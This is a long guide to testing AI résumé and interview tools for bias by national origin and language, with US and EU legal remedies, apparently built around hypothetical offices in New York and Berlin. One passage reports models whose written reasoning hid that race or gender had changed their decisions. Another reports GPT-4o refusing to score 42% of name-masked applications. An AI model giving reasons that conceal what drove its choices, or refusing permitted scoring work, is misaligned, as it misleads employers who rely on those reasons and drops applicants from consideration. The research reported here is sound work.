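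A test that used only "Priya Sharma" might measure a reaction to that one name. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group and put none on more than 12 résumés. Degrees are harder to vary. Gao and colleagues chose schools that suited each job's location and industry, but anyone who replaces Ohio State with a college in Bangalore also has to make sure the courses are comparable. One way is to ask experienced software testers to rate the two course descriptions with the colleges' names removed.

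Before comparing versions, the tester should submit identical copies of some résumés to see how much the mark varies by itself. That also helps determine how many pairs the test needs:

pairs = 7.84 × s² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest average difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired marks. If s is 10 points, 16 pairs are enough to detect a seven-point deduction, but detecting a two-point deduction takes 196. The formula is only approximate for numbers as small as 16, so it is sensible to use more than that.

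The test should cover the whole product, from the upload page to the interview list, with the settings the employer uses. FINDHR's *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-powered software for recruitment*, a toolkit for developers, warns against relying only on tests of separate modules. Even small settings can matter, since Tan and colleagues found that asking for written reasons increased the disparities in some models. The employer will need a test account from the vendor so that invented people don't compete with real applicants.

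If the whole product shows a gap, the tester can look for the stage that causes it. FINDHR's auditing framework covers pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, according to *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In the Berlin tool, these stages would roughly be translation and parsing, the model's mark, and the cut-off. The tester can correct the parsed fields by hand, resubmit them and see whether the gap closes.

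FINDHR also created artificial CVs based on 1,100 donated résumés, as AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* (2022) describes. These CVs could save a tester a lot of writing, but most of the donated résumés were in Spanish. A company in Berlin would still need Polish and Turkish speakers to write résumés the way applicants from Poland and Turkey do.

### Language as a skill and as a proxy

A tool may reward a language that the job needs. To find out whether it is doing something else, the tester can keep the résumé the same and vary only the languages line. These invented marks are averages over many résumés for the New York job, which needs English but not Hindi or French:

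| Languages on the résumé | Average mark |
|---|---|
| English (fluent), French (native) | 81 |
| English (fluent), Hindi (native) | 74 |
| English (fluent), Hindi (learned at college) | 80 |
| English (C2 certificate), French (native) | 81 |
| English (C2 certificate), Hindi (native) | 75 |

The tool seems to mark down people who grew up speaking Hindi, which is very close to marking them down for their origin. French speakers get 81, so it doesn't penalise applicants simply for having another native language. It also barely penalises studying Hindi. Doubts about the applicant's English don't explain the gap either, since a certificate at C2, the top level on the standard European scale, recovers only one point. French may carry some prestige, so a real test should include several other languages.

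If the certificate had raised the last mark to 81, the company would know that the model had been using Hindi to guess that the applicant's English was weak. Hindi would still be a proxy, and an unnecessary one, because the company can test English directly.

The tester should also try a job that does need Hindi. A native speaker and someone who learned it to the same level should gain the same number of points.

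The company can give real applicants a short English exercise based on the job, such as writing a bug report, and compare how often people with similar results advance. If those who list Hindi still advance less often, their English isn't the reason. The people who mark the exercise shouldn't see names or résumés.

An interview tool needs a similar check. Speakers with different accents read the same answers aloud, and the tester scores both the software's transcript and a corrected one. If the score gap between accents disappears with the corrected transcripts, the speech recogniser caused it. If the scores still differ when the words are identical, the tool is probably reacting to the sound of the voice. This doesn't test phrasing, which may have lowered the Indian transcripts' ratings in the study by Rao and colleagues. To test phrasing, the tester could ask writers from India and Britain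 to express the same content in their own way.

### Translation error or origin bias

In Berlin, the tool processes German directly but translates Polish into English first. Suppose bilingual writers produce 200 applications in both German and Polish, and the company submits both versions of each. The results are:

| | Polish version advances | Polish version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **German version advances** | 26 | 34 |
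| **German version rejected** | 12 | 128 |

In total, 60 of the German versions advance (30%) but only 38 of the translated ones (19%). Because each application appears twice, the right check is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results:

(34 − 12)² ÷ (34 + 12) = 484 ÷ 46 ≈ 10.5

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If neither version had an advantage, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.1% of the time.

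Any change of wording can change a mark, which may be why 12 applications did better in translation. Kumar (2026) measured this effect in *Lost in Translation*, a study of stereotypes in ten models and eight languages. An item's score in English correlated only moderately with its score after rewording (0.48) and much less with its score after translation (0.23). The company should therefore also reword the German applications in German. If, for example, 11 then do worse and 10 do better, rewording alone has no clear direction and is unlikely to explain why 34 did worse and 12 did better in translation.

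Kumar also planted known shifts in the data to make sure the test could detect them. The company can do the same by deleting a degree from some of the translations. If that makes no difference to the results, the test is too weak to rely on.

So far the test shows that the Polish route costs people interviews, but the reason could be bad translation or a dislike of Polish applicants. To separate the two, the tester varies the translation and the applicant's origin independently. Every version below reaches the model in English, so the language the model works in doesn't affect the comparison. The two columns of invented marks show what each cause would look like:

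| Version | If translation is the cause | If origin is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Professional English text, German name and degree | 80 | 80 |
| Professional English text, Polish name and degree | 79 | 72 |
| Machine translation from Polish, German name and degree | 72 | 79 |
| Machine translation from Polish, Polish name and degree | 71 | 71 |

The last row is what a typical Polish applicant would submit, and its mark is the same in both columns. Comparing only the first and last rows would show a nine-point gap but not its cause.

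Sometimes neither cause lowers the mark much on its own. If the software translates the Polish degree title *inżynier* as a job title, for example, that error can't appear in a version with a German degree. The marks might then be 80, 79, 79 and 71, with the large drop only in the last row. A bilingual reader can find such errors by comparing each original with its translation, field by field. The reader shouldn't know which applications the tool rejected, or they may search those more carefully. The tester then corrects the errors and submits the applications again. If 25 of the 34 that failed only in translation now advance, translation errors caused most of those failures.

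Translation can also hide origin bias by removing the demographic signal. The tester in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) inserts the signal before translating, so that the ranking software receives it in the translated text. It is still worth checking some of the translations for the Polish name and the languages line. Kumar found three common processing errors that silently erased signs of bias, and a test with such an error would make the tool look fairer than it is.

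### Repeating the test

A result applies only to the version of the tool that produced it. The company should repeat the matched-résumé test whenever the vendor changes the model, prompt, parser or translation software. It should also repeat the test when the company changes the cut-off or starts accepting applications in another language. Vendors don't always announce changes, so it helps to submit the same 50 résumés every week and check whether the scores change. A vendor could adjust its product to do well on résumés it has seen before, so the full test should include new ones each time.

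Real outcomes take longer to build up, so the company can review them once or twice a year. He et al. had trouble deciding how large a gap should trigger an alert, partly because EU law has no fixed threshold. They treat an alert as a reason to investigate, which seems right. One practical choice is to investigate any difference in marks that would change the outcome for more than one applicant in a hundred.

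From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to monitor high-risk tools according to the vendor's instructions and to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The Commission must also publish monitoring guidance for vendors, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. Six months of logs won't cover an annual review, and a New York applicant has 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC. The company should therefore keep its test results for longer than six months, along with the date, the model version, the exact résumés it submitted, and the prompt if the vendor will share it.

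## What to do when a test finds a disparity

If tests show that the tool takes seven points off for "Hindi (native)" in New York, and that Polish and Turkish speakers in Berlin miss out on interviews because of machine translation, the company needs to act quickly. In the US, an employer that sees such a result and keeps the same settings gives claimants evidence of intent. In both cities, every new rejection may create another claim.

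The company can stop using the tool, remove the input that causes the gap, change the model or its instructions, replace a vague score with a better test, correct the scores, or have people review them. Some of these fixes have done poorly in experiments. Correcting scores by group can be unlawful even when the purpose is to undo discrimination.

### Stopping the tool and checking the result

Turning the tool off ends the deduction at once and carries little legal risk for future vacancies. It doesn't settle the claims of people the tool has already rejected, and the recruiters who take over may be biased too. Suspending the cut-off is usually enough while the company looks for a fix.

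The company should also repeat the test with new résumés, because the test's setup may have caused the first result. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) asked nine open-weight models to compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection rates gave an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparison group, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When they were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. A test that uses the product's own scores and cut-off avoids this particular problem.

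### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest fix is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore an applicant's background. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. When the prompt was simple and gave no details about the employer, the gaps by race and gender were close to zero. When it included details a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions.

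Three commercial models showed no measurable racial gap when they had to reason in writing before answering, but the gap returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. An employer therefore can't tell from a model's reasons whether an instruction has worked.

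*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction in Japanese to disregard name and gender would reduce a gender gap in scores. Five models scored versions of 60 Japanese-style résumés with male and female names from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The instruction reduced the gap by about 0.02 points, which could be chance. In Llama 3.3, the gap was statistically significant only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

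Giving the model a fairer persona was also unreliable. Keita and colleagues prompted models to act as a senior HR expert with fairness training and a standardised way of setting pay. The gender gap in salary estimates was larger than with the ordinary recruiter persona in some models and smaller in others.

None of these experiments tested an instruction to ignore national origin or language. Developers have worked on race and gender bias for years, so there is little reason to expect better results for Hindi than for race or gender. If the company tries such an instruction, it should rerun its matched résumés with the full prompt it uses in practice.

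### Removing the signal

In the Japanese study, a filter that replaced names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gender gap. The male and female applications differed only in their names, so only random variation could remain after filtering. The filter may work less well on real applications, where degrees, languages and volunteering can also indicate gender.

GPT-4o also refused to score 42% of the applications with placeholders, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. In a live product, those applicants might drop out of the ranking, so an employer that removes names should track refusals as well as scores.

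For the New York job, which needs only English, the company could delete the languages line from every résumé before scoring. Chen and Xiao tested how much models can still infer about a candidate's background. They wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied the community activities and interests. The models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but their success rate ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

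But that hardly affected the scores. Any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. Deleting the line could therefore remove the score deduction even if the model can still guess who is Indian, because the guess does no harm unless it affects the score. The study used fairly small models, and most of them shortlisted everyone, so the company would still have to check its own tool.

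If a job does need Hindi, the company can replace the language line with a yes-or-no field for whether the applicant has the required level. Similarly, it can give the model a degree's subject and level without the college's name.

The wording of a job advert can also affect the scores a tool gives. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models with 20 pairs of adverts that had identical job titles. One advert in each pair promised equal opportunity, and the other asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit". The models gave non-White candidates considerably lower scores with the second version. The profiles stated each candidate's race outright, and that label was the main cause, so the effect may be weaker with ordinary résumés. Even so, removing "cultural fit" from an advert is an easy change.

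### Changing or editing the model

The vendor can switch to another model, but the new one needs the full test in every language the tool accepts.

A vendor that runs an open-weight model can also edit it. As a model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then moved every new text to the midpoint along that direction:

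**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**

Here **v** is the original list of numbers, **u** is the direction with its length set to 1, and b is the midpoint. If one group averages 2 along the direction and the other averages 4, every résumé ends up at 3.

This worked much better than instructions. The remaining gaps were typically under one percentage point and always below 2.5, even when a college affiliation was the only sign of race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

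The researchers edited only for race (Black and White) and gender (male and female). Origin and language may be harder, because an edit that hides a candidate's Indian origin might also hide that they speak Hindi, which some jobs require. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a closed model from another company can't use it.

### Replacing a general communication score

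If an AI interview for software testers gives Indian applicants low marks for "communication", the company should replace that mark with an English exercise based on the job, such as writing a bug report. Programmers could check whether each report contains enough information to reproduce the fault, and the company could set the pass mark by giving the same exercise to its current testers.

People educated abroad might still fail more often than people educated in the US, but the company could explain what the test measures and why it chose that pass mark. That fits both the American rule on accents and the EU exception for languages a job requires.

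### Adding human review

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to choose three of five candidates for various jobs, with four minutes for each choice. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or its recommendations were neutral. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time.

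Real tools are rarely that biased. When the AI's bias was moderate and modelled on actual systems, participants favoured its preferred group about 70% to 77% of the time, close to the AI's own rate. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were sometimes influenced by them. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and the study varied applicants' race rather than nationality, so professional recruiters might respond differently to a low mark for a Turkish applicant.

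*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters could look at an AI's suggested candidates and then search the CV database themselves, or skip the suggestions. Across 58,765 vacancies, the AI alone produced the least gender-balanced lists, and recruiters who started with its suggestions produced the most balanced. The recruiters decided when to use the AI, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from those where they didn't. The study also does not cover origin.

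The different tasks may explain much of the contrast. Jobindex's recruiters searched for more candidates in results that hid names, photos and gender, while Wilson's participants chose from five people and could see the AI's recommendations. For review to be useful at the invented company, its recruiter would have to read résumés below the cut-off too, and form her own view before seeing the mark.

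### Redesigning a tool and altering results in US law

Title VII bars the New York company from cancelling the deduction by adding seven points to every résumé that lists Hindi. Under a specific provision in the U.S. Code (2011), an employer may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of national origin.

Congress added the ban in 1991, after public employment offices had ranked job seekers' test scores only against those of others in the same racial group. The ban makes no exception for good motives. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) quotes Senator Kennedy as saying that a minimum passing score should not vary with national origin.

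Courts have not settled whether an AI's résumé score is a "test", so the company could argue that it isn't. It could also argue that Hindi isn't a national origin, but it would be adding the points only because Hindi is a proxy for national origin.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) applied similar reasoning to the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams because, as the trial court put it, "too many whites and not enough minorities" would have won promotion. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won. An employer may take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap alone doesn't meet that standard. If courts adopt the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, the standard will be harder to meet, because fewer gaps will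 create liability.

The Court also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Deleting the languages line for future vacancies fits that description well, because the same rule applies to every applicant and nobody's existing result changes.

Acting on a disparity is riskier once a vacancy has a finished shortlist. Scrapping the list because it has few Indians on it would look a lot like New Haven's decision. Rescoring everyone because a matched-résumé test found an error is easier to defend, but someone who lost a place could still sue. The safest course is to honour every invitation already sent and add everyone who passes under the corrected tool, whatever their origin.

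Adding only Indian applicants would be a group preference. The Wisconsin opinion suggested that Congress had not meant to stop "expanded certification", in which an employer adds members of a group to the list of candidates it will consider. But the opinion came seventeen years before *Ricci*, and a private company would be unwise to rely on it.

According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer that keeps its exam results can defend a disparate-impact suit by showing a strong basis for thinking that discarding them would have been disparate treatment. That defense would be weak if the company left the deduction in place, because it can remove the deduction without treating anyone differently by origin.

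### Positive action in EU law

EU law has no separate ban on adjusting scores, but favouring applicants by ethnic origin is direct discrimination unless it counts as positive action. The Racial Equality Directive lets member states adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Germany's AGG lets employers take such measures too, if they are suitable and appropriate.

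The Court of Justice has set the limits on positive action in cases about women. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because the man could still be chosen after an individual assessment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it ruled out preferring a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. But in *Badeck* (2000) it allowed guaranteed interviews for qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented, because an interview does not guarantee a job. How far these rulings apply to ethnic origin is unsettled.

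*Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Poe, 2023) argues that many technical fairness adjustments fail these tests. If engineers train a model to select every group at the same rate, the model automatically favours some applicants without individual assessment. On this view, the adjustment is a more elaborate version of the rule in *Kalanke*.

The argument is persuasive where groups really differ in qualifications and the model erases the difference, but much weaker where the original score was wrong. Poe treats the unadjusted score as the objective assessment, but a matched-résumé test can show that it penalises equally qualified Turkish applicants. Removing that penalty restores equal treatment. Poe also does not object to the softer forms of positive action, which in Poe's classification include voluntarily removing neutral criteria that disadvantage a group.

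Recalibrating scores by document language falls somewhere in between. If machine translation lowers the scores of applications written in Polish by eight points on average, the Berlin company could add eight points to each. A German who writes in Polish would get the correction too, so it doesn't depend on ethnicity or citizenship. But one application may have lost 20 points and another none, and the second would get eight points it hadn't earned. Fixing the translation is a much better permanent solution.

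| Response | Does it work? | Risk in the US | Risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the tool | Yes, but recruiters may be biased too | Low for new vacancies | Low |
| Remove the languages line for everyone | Probably, if that line is the cause | Low | Low |
| Test the English the job needs | Yes, if the pass mark fits the job | Low | Low |
| Add an anti-bias instruction | Unreliable | Low, but a poor defense if it fails | The same |
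| Change or edit the model | Only a new test can tell | Low | Low |
| Add human review | Depends on what reviewers see first | Low, unless they favour a group | Low, and it helps with the GDPR |
| Add points by document language | On average, but not for each person | High | Moderate |
| Add points or lower the cut-off by origin | It equalises rates | Title VII bans it | High if automatic |

### Records and legal privilege

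US employers must keep application records for at least a year under federal rules, and for longer in some states. Once someone files a charge, the employer must keep everything relevant until the case ends. The duty to preserve evidence can begin earlier, when the employer has good reason to expect a lawsuit, and a test that finds a disparity may be enough. The employer should therefore save the tool's prompt and settings before changing them.

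Attorney-client privilege may prevent a claimant from obtaining the test itself, as it did with Workday's bias-testing data. Privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A claimant could still ask what the settings were in March and when they changed, or pay for her own test.

A company that wants credit for its testing, or needs to show a "strong basis in evidence" under *Ricci*, will generally have to disclose the results. It could reasonably have lawyers direct the investigation of past liability while engineers run the routine tests it expects to disclose.

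Some employers worry that fixing the tool will look like an admission. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a claimant from using a later fix to prove fault, and some courts have applied it in discrimination cases. The claimant may still use the fix to show that a better alternative was feasible, if the employer disputes that.

German courts have no American-style discovery, so privilege matters less in Berlin. But a German judge can count a refusal to disclose information against the employer, and a US court can order the company to produce documents it holds in Germany. The AI Act requires the Berlin office to delete any data on applicants' ethnic origin, but the office can keep the invented résumés, their scores and the totals.

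### What to put in the vendor's contract

Most of these steps depend on the vendor. An employer that signs a standard contract may be unable to submit invented résumés, see the prompt or learn when the model changes.

The employer's contract with the vendor should provide a test account and permission to use it. It should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, prompt, parser or translation software, and let the employer keep the old version until it has tested the new one. It should list the languages the vendor has tested, with results for each. The vendor should also agree to preserve logs when a claim is likely and to help answer applicants' requests for explanations within the legal deadlines.

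The vendor contract needs a separate clause on who pays if the employer is held liable. In *Northwest Airlines* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII had no right to make its unions share the cost. An employer probably couldn't make a vendor share it either, unless the vendor had promised to pay. The vendor will want to exclude losses caused by the employer's settings, which is fair for a citizenship filter the employer switched on, but not for a deduction hidden in the vendor's model. A deadline for fixing a confirmed disparity, with a right to end the contract if the vendor misses it, may be worth more than a promise of compensation.

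### The order of action in New York

1. Suspend the cut-off and have recruiters read every new résumé before they see its mark. With 800 applicants a year, that is about 15 a week.
2. Ask a lawyer to decide which records the company must preserve, and tell the vendor to preserve its own.
3. Repeat the matched-résumé test with new résumés, checking the languages line, the degree and the name separately.
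4. Remove the languages line for all applicants to jobs that need only English. If the degree still lowers marks, hide the college's name or ask the vendor for another model.
5. Run the whole test again with the real prompt, and restore the cut-off only if the gap has closed.
6. For vacancies that are still open, rescore everyone the tool rejected and interview all who now pass. Honour the invitations already sent.

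### The order of action in Berlin

1. Stop rejecting machine-translated applications automatically, and have someone who reads Polish or Turkish assess the originals.
2. Do the same for translated applications the tool has already rejected, starting with jobs that are still open.
3. Consult the works council, if there is one, before changing the selection rules. In Germany its consent is necessary for hiring guidelines, including those an employer draws up with AI.
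4. Correct the translation errors or switch to a model that reads the originals directly. Test Polish and Turkish separately, because a fix for one may not help the other.
5. If neither works, ask for applications in English, which the job requires anyway.
6. Test Turkish and Polish names, languages and degrees together in well-written English. Until the translation works, its errors can hide a penalty for origin.
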